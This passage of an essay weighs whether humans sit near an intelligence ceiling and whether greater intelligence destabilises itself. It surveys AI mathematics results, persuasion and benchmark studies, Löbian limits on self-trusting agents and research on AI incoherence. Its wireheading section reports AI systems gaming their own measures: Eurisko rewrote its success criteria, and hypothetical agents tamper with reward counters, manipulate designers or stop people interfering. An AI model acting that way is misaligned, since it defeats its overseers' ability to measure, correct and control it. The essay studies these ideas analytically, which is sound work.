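### Better thinking or more work?

The Yang–Mills proof extends a programme Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. In Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem statement, says the programme had no obvious showstoppers but was very complicated. He believes "ten Balabans" would have finished it by the 1990s. If he is right, the model did a great deal of skilled work that people could have done but didn't. Woit similarly finds few new ideas in the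 material the committee has since released.

Some other results fit this explanation less well. OpenAI also claims to have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is roughly that no algorithm can solve every case of 3-SAT, a standard hard problem, without the work growing exponentially as the cases get larger. Most computer scientists believed the hypothesis, and if it is false, more people trying to prove it would not have helped. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI rivendica tre scoperte scientifiche, c’è anche Kakeya* reports that the reviewers include Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped propose the hypothesis in 1999. Anthropic has also announced a faster 3-SAT algorithm. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* explains that neither claim would settle whether P equals NP, so the limits on exact search would remain open.

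In November the company Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns when quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones. Its research system, running on an unreleased Anthropic model, found a complete proof on the third day. The proof draws on earlier human work, but the key step was a new inequality that the system derived by pairing up binary inputs in an unusual way, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI*. The proof has passed Lean's checks but not peer review. Human mathematicians also add new steps to other people's methods, so it would be unfair to dismiss the proof as just a recombination of earlier work.

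### Persuasion

Persuasion has no answer key and no obvious top score. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) compared how well people and AI systems could change other people's minds in typed conversations. The AI systems were more persuasive than both ordinary people and elite competitive debaters.

The researchers then recruited 19 professional canvassers from a British firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The canvassers shifted attitudes by 6.9 percentage points. The AI shifted them by 5.9 points more (95 per cent confidence interval 4.3 to 7.5), nearly doubling the effect. The AI also raised more real money for charity. The canvassers increased donations by 6.6 points over a control group, while the confidence interval for the AI was 16.6 to 26.0 points.

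Typed conversation favours the AI, because canvassers can't use their voice or manner, and a language model can produce a relevant fact about almost any charity within seconds. But recall is probably not the whole explanation. The researchers had people rate their conversation partners on seven mechanisms that might lead someone to give, including emotional activation as well as information, and the AI scored higher on all seven. However, people who found a conversation convincing may have rated everything about it highly. The study is good evidence that experienced professionals are not near the limit of persuasion by text. It is weaker evidence about the most persuasive people alive, or about persuasion in person.

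### Learning an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games that come with no instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. Its maker, ARC Prize, measures whether players finish and how many actions they need. Humans can solve every game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for Astra, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent.

The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Astra scored 96.7 per cent with this adapter, even when its reasoning effort was set to "none".

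It is easy to compare scores from different harnesses by mistake. Many news reports set Astra's 99.9 per cent beside 7.8 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown how much the harness can affect a score.

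The Standard score is better for comparing models from different companies, but the higher score seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, since a human player does not lose their train of thought between moves. A sceptic could answer that deciding what to write down is part of intelligence, and that Astra did it badly enough to lose over a third of the marks.

ARC-AGI-3 also comes close to testing Chollet's claim that smart people already learn at nearly the best possible efficiency, because the number of actions reflects how much experience a player needs. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. The median player could evidently improve a lot. But the baseline is the median among members of the public who completed each level, and ARC Prize had not selected them for skill at puzzles. A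 very good player might need as few actions as Astra. The count also leaves out everything Astra learned in training and everything the player learned in childhood.

ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has human-level general intelligence, and it notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which real life often lacks.

### Open-ended research

The clearest failure is in research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the central questions of two AI papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading conference, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question, and the papers' authors, who graded the output, rejected both results.

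Two papers are a very small sample, and their authors may have favoured approaches like their own. The agents also had less time than people usually spend on a paper, and they ran on models that predated Astra. Even so, the human researchers made progress on these questions and the agents did not, so good humans were still ahead in this domain in mid-2026.

AI systems may be worse at judging what matters than at solving well-defined problems. On 24 November OpenAI published a long manuscript on how fast computers can multiply matrices. The computer scientists Or Zamir and Ryan Williams noticed that one of its intermediate steps was a bound on the size of logic circuits that would settle a question open since the early 1970s. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, OpenAI had not presented the bound as a discovery, and Zamir says it is unclear whether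 anyone there had noticed its significance. Specialists have yet to confirm the bound.

AI output also varies in quality far more than an expert's would. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, the mathematician Daniel Litt says that models together solved perhaps eight problems in the first round of First Proof, a test of research mathematics, but "also produced thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". A checker can filter out the garbage in mathematics, but in most other fields a person has to read it.

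A very strong result in one domain is weak evidence of ability in another. A machine could prove theorems that no human can prove and still be bad at working with colleagues. Chilson and Schwitzgebel mean this unevenness when they call artificial intelligence strange.

### Does human training data cap AI?

A defender of the near-maximum claim may suspect that AI systems do well only because they have learned from human work, and that they will level off at the limits of that work. Language models first learn by predicting text, most of which people wrote. On this view, a perfect imitator of human writing would think only as well as humans do.

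But predicting a text can be harder than writing it. A chemist reporting a measurement only has to read it off an instrument, while a model that predicts the number before seeing it has to know some chemistry. A model can also combine facts and methods from more fields than any one person has mastered, so it need not resemble any individual human, even if everything it learns comes from humans.

Developers can also go beyond imitation by setting a model problems and rewarding it for correct answers, even if no human has used its methods. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go entirely by playing against itself, then won 100 games to nil against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. In mathematics, Lean can be used to reward correct proofs, as the rules of Go were used to reward wins, because it can check proofs that no human has seen.

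The worry is more reasonable where human opinion is the only way to judge an answer. If people reward a model for research ideas that they find promising, it may learn to match their judgement, including their blind spots. That would fit the evidence so far, in which AI systems do best where answers are easy to check and worse at choosing what to investigate. Persuasion fits too, because an experimenter can see whether somebody donated. If there is a cap in fields that rely on human opinion, it is a limit of the training method, and another method might get past it, as in Chalmers's example of gains that level off.

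### The version that survives

It is no longer plausible that the best humans are near the ceiling in every intellectual field. Mathematics has attracted some of the ablest people for centuries, and in 2026 AI systems solved many problems that those people had failed to solve. Even if half of the unchecked manuscripts turn out to be wrong, the solutions with sound Lean proofs are enough to show this. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) calls such results an existence proof that AI can contribute significantly to mathematics. These results come from a system that fails at most of the problems it tries, so there is no reason to think it is near the ceiling either.

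A more careful sceptic can say that AI systems surpass us in speed, breadth and persistence, but that no single step of their thinking is better than what a first-rate human could do. Witten's remark supports this, and nothing in the record rules it out. Hutter suggests one way to test it, which is to play back an advanced mind's reasoning slowly and see whether people can follow it. So far the results are hard to interpret. The Yang–Mills committee said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof, and a colleague of the mathematician Melissa Lee could not follow the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. But Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the manuscripts as AI slop, and readers could fail to follow a badly written proof even if its ideas were within their reach. We will know more once mathematicians have rewritten the proofs and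 can say whether they might have had the main ideas themselves.

The near-maximum claim also loses most of its interest if it is limited to the quality of thinking. If speed and breadth can produce in 88 hours what specialists had failed to produce in decades, the same advantages could amount to superintelligence once they extend to nearly every domain. A sceptic can cite the research study as evidence that they won't extend that far. But even if the models' thinking is only of human quality, it already covers more of mathematics than most people expected.

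## How greater intelligence might undermine itself

AI systems that outperform people are evidence against the near-maximum claim but not against the instability claim. The instability claim needs a mechanism that does more damage as intelligence rises, becomes serious only well above the human level, and affects every design. The last requirement is hard to meet, because a single design that stayed stable far above the human range would refute the claim, even if every other design became unstable. Few writers have proposed mechanisms with this claim in mind, but work on AI goals and self-modification contains several candidates.

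### Tampering with the reward

In the 1950s James Olds and Peter Milner implanted electrodes in the reward areas of rats' brains and gave each rat a lever that switched on the current. The rats pressed it without rest and crossed an electrified grid to reach it. They lost all interest in food, water, sleep and sex, and died early. Yampolskiy's *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* surveys the same problem in machines. AI researchers call it wireheading, which means triggering a reward directly instead of doing what the reward is meant to encourage.

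Greater intelligence might make this worse. Suppose a factory robot earns between 0 and 1 points an hour, depending on how well it works, and averages 0.8. If it rewires the points counter to show 1 permanently, it gains 0.2 points an hour. If it tries and fails, its owners switch it off and it earns nothing more. Tampering therefore earns more on average once the chance of success is above 80 per cent. A cleverer robot is more likely to succeed, but it also earns more from doing its job, so it needs a higher chance of success before tampering is worthwhile.

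In 2011, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau analysed the problem mathematically by giving idealised agents a "delusion box", which lets an agent change what it observes. Yampolskiy reports that an agent seeking only reward will use the box, because the reward is one of its observations. In related work, they found that an agent whose only aim is to preserve its original code never chooses to modify itself, while agents that seek goals or knowledge will modify themselves under pressure from their environment.

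The usual reply, which Yampolskiy credits to Bill Hibbard, is to build agents that value states of the world rather than the signal. Suppose an agent wants there to be more paperclips, and it can either make 100 or alter its records to show a million. It judges the predicted result of each plan by the goal it has now. Altering the records produces no paperclips, so the agent rejects that plan, even though its future self would be pleased with the result. Greater intelligence helps such an agent because it can predict more accurately what tampering would do. Many people turn down heroin for a similar reason. They expect to enjoy it, but they care about other things that it would ruin.

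However, the agent has to express its goal in terms of its own model of the world, which changes as the agent learns. If its goal refers to atoms as indivisible particles, it's unclear what the goal means once the agent discovers electrons. Yampolskiy concludes that wireheading in self-improving systems "above a certain capacity" is still unsolved.

He also gives some indication of where that capacity lies. Designers can hide the reward function or build it into the hardware. He expects this to work for systems below the human level, but a superintelligence would probably break the security or manipulate its designers. If so, the danger begins when a system can outwit its designers, and that need not take ability far above the human level.

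Wireheading can also happen in systems far below superintelligence. Doug Lenat's program Eurisko, from the late 1970s, could rewrite its own rules. One night it changed them so that making no errors counted for as much as making discoveries, and then met its new goal by doing nothing until morning. Another time, one of its rules got a very high rating by adding itself to the lists of rules that had proposed good ideas. Lenat solved the problem by moving the code that measured success to a place where Eurisko couldn't change it.

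Developers will do the same whenever they find an idle machine, and nobody will pay for copies of a system that does nothing. But a cleverer wireheader might not be idle. Yampolskiy lists two possibilities. It could try to stop people from interfering with its reward, or gather matter to build more and more memory for storing a larger number. Such a system would have abandoned its intended purpose, but it would still plan and build very effectively, which would be evidence against the instability claim.

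### Trusting a successor

An agent that judges changes by its present goals also needs to know what each change will do. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve building very similar agents, which approve others in turn. They found that an agent that requires proof before it approves a successor has trouble approving one that reasons as powerfully as it does.

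The trouble comes from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Take any formal system that is at least strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. If the system can prove "if X has a proof, then X is true", it can already prove X. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) puts it in symbols, where Σ is the system and ⊢ means "derives":

if Σ ⊢ (Prov(X) → X), then Σ ⊢ X

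The theorem implies that no consistent system can guarantee all its proofs in advance, including proofs of statements it hasn't settled yet, though we might expect a sensible system to do so. It can't give this guarantee even when X is the falsehood 0 = 1. A system that could prove "if 0 = 1 has a proof, then 0 = 1" could also prove that 0 = 1, which would make it inconsistent.

A hypothetical agent, A, takes an action only if theory T proves that the action is safe. A is considering whether to build B, a faster agent that would follow the same rule using the same theory.

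1. A cannot list everything B will do, since the point of building B is that it will find plans A would miss.
2. A can prove that B will take an action only if T proves the action safe.
3. To approve B, A has to get from "T proves this action safe" to "this action is safe" for every action B might take.
4. By Löb's theorem, T allows that step only for actions that T already proves safe. A has no such proofs for plans it hasn't thought of.
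5. So A cannot approve B by its own standard.

An agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. According to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), each agent can prove its successor's theory consistent only if that theory proves strictly less than its own. Suppose the first agent's theory has 100 layers, and each layer can prove the one below it sound. Each descendant must give up a layer, so the agent can have 99 generations of descendants before the layers run out. This looks like intelligence undermining itself, because every improvement in speed reduces reasoning power.

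A reasoner that proves things about its own choices can fail in other ways. Suppose an agent must choose between $5 and $10, and it finds a proof that it will take the $5. In standard logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so the agent can also prove "if I take the $10, I will get nothing". It therefore takes the $5, which makes the original proof correct. *Achilles Heels* calls such proofs spurious. An agent that is willing to defy proofs about itself faces "troll bridge" problems instead, in which it turns down a safe and profitable action because it can prove that only a faulty reasoner would take it.

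These problems affect a simple theorem-prover on a laptop as much as a superintelligence, so none of them appears only above a certain level of intelligence. The Löbian obstacle also does no harm to a mind that doesn't modify itself. A strict agent would refuse to rewrite itself and stay as capable as it was.

Several proposals partly avoid the obstacle. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests either forbidding the successor to act, so that it only helps to find proofs, or restricting which parts of its own code a machine may rewrite. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) changes the logic. Löb's theorem assumes that agents believe the consequences of their beliefs, believe that they have those beliefs, and believe everything their logic proves. The paper shows that common logics of knowledge and belief make these assumptions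 and become inconsistent once agents can form sentences about themselves. It offers two logics that avoid the problem.

Agents can also stop insisting on proof. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on this by defining an agent as trusting its later self if it would not prefer to modify that self. The paper assumes that results depend only on how an agent behaves. Under that assumption, for any plan that involves self-modification, another plan produces the same behaviour without it and does equally well, so the agent never has a positive reason to rewrite itself.

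This proof covers an agent that chooses all its future behaviour in a single calculation, which no realistic agent can do. An agent that decides step by step may fail to coordinate with itself. In an example from Demski and colleagues, an agent presses a red or a green button, loses its memory of the choice, and chooses again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that it presses red the other time, it will press red this time too and get $5 instead of $10. To show that step-by-step agents trust themselves, Demski and colleagues have to assume that such problems don't arise, and they call this assumption unjustifiable. *Understanding Trust* presents all its results as sketches.

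*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the even harder problem of building a successor that is more intelligent than its maker and still trustworthy. Nobody has a general proof that a self-improving mind would keep its goals. But people trust their future selves without proof, and *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* notes that AI's recent successes come from statistical learning instead of logic. The missing proof is a serious problem for anyone who wants a guarantee of safety, but it gives little reason to expect that advanced minds will break down.

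### Goals that change

A mind could also change its goals until they no longer supported its intelligence. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, remarks that an intelligent mind with "an urgent desire to be stupid" might not stay intelligent for long. This is a small qualification to his view that how intelligent a mind is puts almost no restriction on what it ultimately wants. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a version of that view that excludes such goals, and he finds it hard to see how a mind with one could have become intelligent. He also excludes goals that are too complicated to use, such as one that takes an agent twenty years to check.

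For this to threaten a typical superintelligence, an ordinary goal would have to turn into one of these. Bostrom argues that an agent has a reason to protect its present goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. But he allows that it might change them to become a partner others can trust, to please or frustrate others who care what it wants, or because it wants to become a certain kind of agent. It might also delete a part of its goals that takes more resources to store than it will ever be worth. Of these exceptions, only the wish to satisfy others looks dangerous, since rivals might refuse to make peace until the agent reduced its own abilities. Even after disarming in this way, the agent could still be far above humans.

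Accidental drift seems more likely. If every rewrite has a 1 per cent chance of corrupting a system's goals, the goals have a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 rewrites (0.99^100) and less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving 500. But the risk may not stay constant, because a more capable mind should be better at checking its work. If the risk starts at 1 per cent and halves with each rewrite, the total risk never exceeds 2 per cent. Software can also keep exact copies of its original goals and compare later versions with them. We don't know whether checking would improve faster than the systems became harder to check.

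Even if drift happens, it usually won't make a mind less capable. A mind whose goal changes from making paperclips to making stamps is as intelligent as before. Armstrong asks people who think all superintelligences would end up with the same goals why accidents wouldn't scatter those goals more widely instead. A few of the scattered goals might be hostile to intelligence, but systems with those goals would lose out to systems without them. This competition wouldn't help preserve the goals the designers wanted. Drift also depends on the number of rewrites, not the level of intelligence, so a mind that stopped rewriting itself would stop drifting.

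### Loosemore's contradiction

Loosemore (2014) argues in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* that some imagined superintelligences are logically incoherent. The nanny is an AI instructed to maximise human happiness. It decides to put everyone on a dopamine drip and carries on when its programmers protest.

Loosemore says any system that intelligent would know that its reasoning can go wrong. Some of its concepts are vague, its probability estimates may be wrong, and it has to cut its searches short. Yet the nanny treats its conclusion as beyond question. Loosemore calls this the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility and thinks no coherent mind could accept it while knowing about its own errors.

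Loosemore writes at one point that such a machine would "blow a logical fuse", which sounds like the instability claim, but he thinks it would more probably notice the contradiction and redesign itself to weigh many weak constraints at once, as he believes human brains do. It would then be a stable superintelligence, and in his view a safe one. So even if he is right, he has ruled out only one family of designs. Those designs would run into trouble as soon as they understood their own fallibility, which humans already do. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which have more in common with his alternative than with the logical machines he criticises.

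The nanny also probably doesn't contradict itself. It can accept that its programmers meant something else without having the goal of doing what they meant. Most people who use contraception know that evolution favoured sex because it leads to children, and they aren't being illogical. Loosemore is more convincing about matters of fact. A mind that couldn't revise its factual conclusions in light of new evidence would make serious mistakes, but those mistakes would make it unlikely to reach superintelligence.

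### Reflection and the loss of motivation

The Norwegian philosopher Peter Wessel Zapffe thought that humans had already become too intelligent. In *The Last Messiah* (1933), he compares us to prehistoric deer that supposedly died out because their antlers had grown too heavy. Dierna, in *Peter Wessel Zapffe*, explains his view of consciousness with the image of a sharp sword that has no hilt. In this view, consciousness helped people to survive but also harms them, because they want existence to have a meaning and self-awareness makes them see that it has none. Zapffe thought that people cope by limiting what they let themselves think about.

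In *Superintelligence and the Burden of Intelligence*, a paper in the undergraduate philosophy journal *Episteme*, Wang (2025) applies Zapffe's ideas to AI. One could argue, following Zapffe, that as a mind becomes more intelligent, it sees more clearly that nothing ultimately justifies its goals and finds it harder to deceive itself, until at some point it loses all motivation and stops acting.

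Bostrom cites David Hume's view that beliefs cannot motivate anyone without some desire. By the same reasoning, believing that a goal is unjustified shouldn't make a mind give it up unless the mind also wants its goals to be justified. A chess program, for example, keeps playing without any reason to want to win. AI systems that learn from human writing might pick up the human desire for meaning, so designers can't assume that it will be absent. But designers would notice if a system gave up, and would retrain it.

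Zapffe also put the threshold in the wrong place. He thought humans had already passed it, but more than eight billion of us are still functioning. A defender of the instability claim would have to explain why our ways of coping would fail only for minds far more intelligent than ours.

### Minds too large to act as one

A very large mind faces a physical problem because signals take time to cross it. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. The fastest nerve fibres, at about 100 metres a second, carry a signal across a 15-centimetre brain in 1.5 milliseconds. Light travels 450 kilometres in that time, so a machine that thought at human speed could be that wide before signals took longer to cross it than to cross a brain.

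A faster mind has to be smaller, because delays seem longer to it. If it thinks s times as fast as a human, every delay seems s times as long, and its greatest width falls to 450/s kilometres. The table also shows how long a signal to the far side of the Earth would seem to take, given that an optical fibre carries it there in about a tenth of a second.

| Speed of thought (human = 1) | Greatest width with a brain's delay | Apparent delay to the far side of the Earth |
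|---|---|---|
| 1 | 450 km | 0.1 seconds |
| 1,000 | 450 m | 1 minute 40 seconds |
| 1,000,000 | 45 cm | 28 hours |

These widths are upper limits, because signals in real wires and fibres are slower than light in empty space.

During a long delay, the parts of a mind learn different things and may act on conflicting plans. One part might sell a company's shares while another is still buying them. If each of 1,000 parts had to consult every other part, the mind would have to keep 499,500 pairs in agreement. A hierarchy reduces this work. If each coordinator handles ten parts or ten lower coordinators, 1,000 parts need three levels and a million need six. However, each level adds delay and may lose detail.

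Human organisations have coped with long delays in communication. In the eighteenth century a letter from London took about six months to reach Calcutta, yet the East India Company ruled large parts of India, although its local officials enriched themselves at its expense. Copies of one AI would start with the same goals and so have less reason to cheat one another, but their goals might diverge if each copy rewrote itself separately. Armstrong thinks that two agents with different goals could form a single system with little loss of efficiency, provided they had a method for settling disputes. This may not hold for larger numbers of agents, and only measurements can show whether real AI systems become less consistent as they grow more capable.

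Delay and disagreement set a limit, but it could be far above human level. A computer 450 metres wide that thought 1,000 times as fast as we do would be within that limit. A mind that reached the limit would not have to collapse. If adding another building full of processors slowed it down, it could switch them off or let them run as a separate mind. Further growth would then bring no benefit, but it would do no harm either. Competition might push a mind to keep growing and accept looser control over its parts, as empires have done. If it broke up, the parts would become rivals, and each could still be far more intelligent than any human.

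## Do more capable AI systems behave less coherently?

The best-known evidence for anything like the instability claim grew out of a hypothesis that Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, an AI researcher now at Anthropic, published in 2023. He suggested that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently, and called this the "hot mess" theory, after the slang term for a person whose life is in disorder. He observed that humans seem to be the cleverest animals, yet we keep changing our goals and sabotaging our own plans.

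The theory is broader, and therefore easier to test, than the instability claim, which only requires problems to appear far above the human level. If greater intelligence reduces coherence at every level, we should already see this pattern among animals, organisations and today's AI systems.

### A survey of opinions

Sohl-Dickstein first tested the idea with a small survey, whose design *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) describes. Four people each listed examples of one category: AI models, non-human organisms, well-known humans, or institutions such as companies and governments. Five others ranked all 60 entries by intelligence, and six different people ranked them by coherence. None of the raters knew the hypothesis. Among living creatures, AI models and institutions alike, entries ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

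The raters mostly agreed about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence, perhaps because they had to judge two things at once: how well we can explain an entity's behaviour as the pursuit of one fixed goal, and how free it is of self-undermining behaviour. A thermostat does very well on the first because it only does one thing. A woman who raises children, writes novels and plays chess does worse, even if none of these interferes with the others. Sohl-Dickstein also raised the possibility that we understand the aims of simple creatures better, in which case a crow may look less coherent than a sea anemone only because we can't tell what the crow is trying to do.

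Even if the raters were right, a less coherent agent can be more effective. Sohl-Dickstein suggested thinking of effective ability as raw ability multiplied by the share of it that an agent applies coherently. If raw ability rises from 10 to 100 while the share falls from 0.8 to 0.4, effective ability rises from 8 to 40. The agent would become less effective only if the share fell below 0.08.

### Bias, variance and error incoherence

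Hägele and colleagues, including Sohl-Dickstein, used measurements instead of opinions. They gave AI models the same task at least 30 times and calculated how much of the error was the same every time.

Suppose a model estimates a quantity over and over. The average of its estimates may be off target, which is bias, and the individual estimates may scatter around that average, which is variance. If we measure error as the average squared distance from the right answer, it splits exactly into two parts:

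error = bias² + variance

Error incoherence is the second part as a share of the whole:

error incoherence = variance / error

A score of 0 means the model makes the same mistake every time, as we would expect if it steadily pursued the wrong goal. A score of 1 means its mistakes have no consistent direction, as we would expect of a hot mess.

The score can go up while a model becomes more consistent. The following numbers are invented.

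| | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.2 |
| Newer model | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.5 |

The newer model makes a tenth of the error. Its answers also scatter half as much, with the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) falling from 0.2 to 0.1. Yet its error incoherence is two and a half times as high, because bias fell faster than variance. A rising incoherence score therefore doesn't show that a system is becoming more erratic.

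The study tested some of the best models available in summer 2025: Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, o3-mini and o4-mini from OpenAI, and the Qwen3 family from Alibaba. The models answered multiple-choice questions from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and MMLU, a test of general knowledge. They also tried to fix bugs in real software on SWE-bench, where automatic tests check each repair, and answered safety questions, such as how they would react to being disconnected.

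### Longer reasoning

Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average. For every task and every frontier model, error incoherence rose as the reasoning got longer. On SWE-bench, it also rose with the number of actions the model took.

Models reason for longer about harder questions and are also more likely to get them wrong. To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split the answers to each question at the median reasoning length. The half with longer reasoning showed much higher error incoherence, although the two halves were about equally accurate.

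This comparison holds the question constant, but it doesn't show that thinking for longer makes a model erratic. Uncertainty may cause both the longer reasoning and the erratic answers, because a model that can't settle on an answer keeps reasoning and then picks one more or less at random. Critics have also suggested that on many questions a short plausible argument supports only one or two of the options, while a long one can support almost any. If so, the extra scatter would come from the questions and tell us little about the models.

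Two other results in the study make length an unlikely cause. When Hägele and colleagues gave the models a larger budget for reasoning, error incoherence fell slightly for all except Sonnet 4. They also collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups. Averaging E answers divides the variance by E and leaves the bias unchanged. For the newer model in the table, averaging ten answers would cut the variance from 0.01 to 0.001 and error incoherence from 0.5 to 0.09.

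Hägele and colleagues point out that an agent can't average actions it can't undo. But it can often draft several plans and compare them before it acts. An agent with plenty of spare computing power could do this routinely.

### Larger models

Model size had a mixed effect on incoherence. The Qwen3 models share a design and go up to 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. The larger models were more accurate on MMLU questions of every difficulty. Across the family, error incoherence fell with size on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest. Hägele and colleagues describe the trend on the hardest questions as noisy. Google's Gemma 3 family showed a similar pattern on those questions, but Meta's Llama 3 did not.

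Ordinary learning could produce a pattern like this. Suppose a model completes a task with probability p. If we count success as 1 and failure as 0, the variance is p(1 − p). This is zero for a model that always fails, peaks at 0.25 when p is one half, and returns to zero for a model that always succeeds. A model therefore becomes more erratic as it goes from hopeless to middling at a task, then steadier as it improves further. To support the instability claim, a model would have to master a task and then become erratic at it as its intelligence kept rising.

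Hägele and colleagues also built a toy version of a goal-seeking AI. They wrote a program that moves downhill in fixed-size steps on a bowl-shaped mathematical surface. They then trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to imitate its steps. The networks had between 47,000 and 5 million parameters. Each network took 2,048 steps on its own from each of 4,096 starting points, and its error was its final distance from the bottom.

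Error incoherence rose as the walks went on. Larger networks finished closer to the bottom, but extra size reduced bias much faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

This experiment isolates the question well, but the result is weak evidence about advanced AI. The smallest networks lost the path at some point and stopped making progress, which reduced their variance and made them look more coherent. The networks also learned only to copy single steps. They were not rewarded for reaching the bottom or trained to recover from their own mistakes, though a developer who wanted a reliable agent would train for both.

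Hägele and colleagues do not test why incoherence might grow, but they offer a theoretical reason to expect it. A language model is a dynamical system, in which each state leads to the next by some rule, and almost none of the possible dynamical systems steadily pursue a fixed goal. This is true, but training doesn't pick a system at random. Almost none of the possible systems write grammatical English either, yet training produces models that do. AI companies also put a lot of effort into training models to finish long tasks.

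### Disputes about the measure

The study drew strong criticism, much of it about the word "incoherence". A model with a squared bias of one in a million and a variance of one in a thousand is almost always right, and most people would call it coherent, but its error incoherence is 0.999. A broken program that gives the same wrong answer to everything scores 0.

The score also compares separate runs, whereas coherence in the ordinary sense is largely about what happens within a single run. Suppose an agent chooses a goal at random each time it starts, then pursues it skilfully for years. Its results vary a great deal between runs, but nobody watching one run would call it incoherent. If another agent abandoned its plan halfway through every run, always in the same way, its errors would score as perfectly coherent.

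Hägele and colleagues accepted part of this criticism. The revised version of *The Hot Mess of AI* uses "error-incoherence", where the abstract on the website of ICLR, the conference that published it, uses "incoherence". In the revised summary on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, they explain that they mainly want to know what errors look like, regardless of how many there are. They call the relationship between intelligence and error incoherence "inconsistent". They still regard the results as evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. What AI failures look like is a reasonable question to study, but it differs from whether intelligence undermines itself.

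A more technical objection came in October 2026. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the multiple-choice data. In the standard format, where each answer is a single letter, Hägele and colleagues used a logarithmic measure of error. Let g be the share of answers that are correct, and m the share that match the model's most common answer. Graham and colleagues show that for one question the score is then roughly

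error incoherence ≈ (1 − m) / (1 − g)

If the most common answer is correct, m equals g and the score is about 1, no matter how rarely the model makes a mistake. Graham and colleagues illustrate this with made-up sets of nine answers, which they scored with the original code.

| How the nine answers split | Error incoherence |
|---|---|
| 8 correct, 1 wrong | 1.000 |
| 1 correct, 8 on the same wrong option | 0.125 |
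| 4 correct, 3 on one wrong option and 2 on the other | 0.997 |
| 3 on each of the three options | 0.940 |

The model in the first row is right eight times out of nine but gets the highest possible score for incoherence. A model that spreads its answers evenly over all three options scores lower.

The same thing happens across many questions. The overall score is roughly the number of answers that depart from the model's usual answer, divided by the number that are wrong. Suppose two models answer 100 questions ten times each. The weaker one always gives the same wrong answer to 40 questions and is right eight times out of ten on the other 60. It departs from its usual answer 120 times and is wrong 520 times, so it scores 0.23. The stronger one always gives the same wrong answer to 5 questions and is right nine times out of ten on the other 95. It departs from its usual answer 95 times and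 is wrong 145 times, so it scores 0.66. The stronger model departs from its usual answer less often but scores nearly three times as high.

The coding measure has a similar problem, even though it uses squared errors. Suppose a model's repairs pass a given automatic test in a share p of its runs. The error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p), so error incoherence is p. A model that passes in nine runs out of ten scores 0.9 and one that passes in one run out of ten scores 0.1, although both depart from their usual result in one run out of ten.

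Graham and colleagues then applied four other measures to the data from Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3. These included how often two answers to the same question disagree, and the lapse rate, which is how often a model misses a question it usually gets right. In every family, all four measures were lower for the largest model than for the smallest, both on GPQA and on the hardest fifth of MMLU.

This largely removes the multiple-choice evidence that larger models behave less consistently. It does not explain the link between longer reasoning and less consistent behaviour, since Graham and colleagues only compared models of different sizes. Hägele and colleagues also report that asking frontier models for probabilities instead of single letters gave similar results.

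### Contradictions and preferences

A model can vary its answers without being incoherent if it reads an ambiguous question differently each time or is indifferent between the options. To rule out both explanations, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short questions, such as whether it's fine to drive home after four beers. Each model answered every question 20 times, and another AI model sorted the answers into positions that nobody could sincerely hold at the same time.

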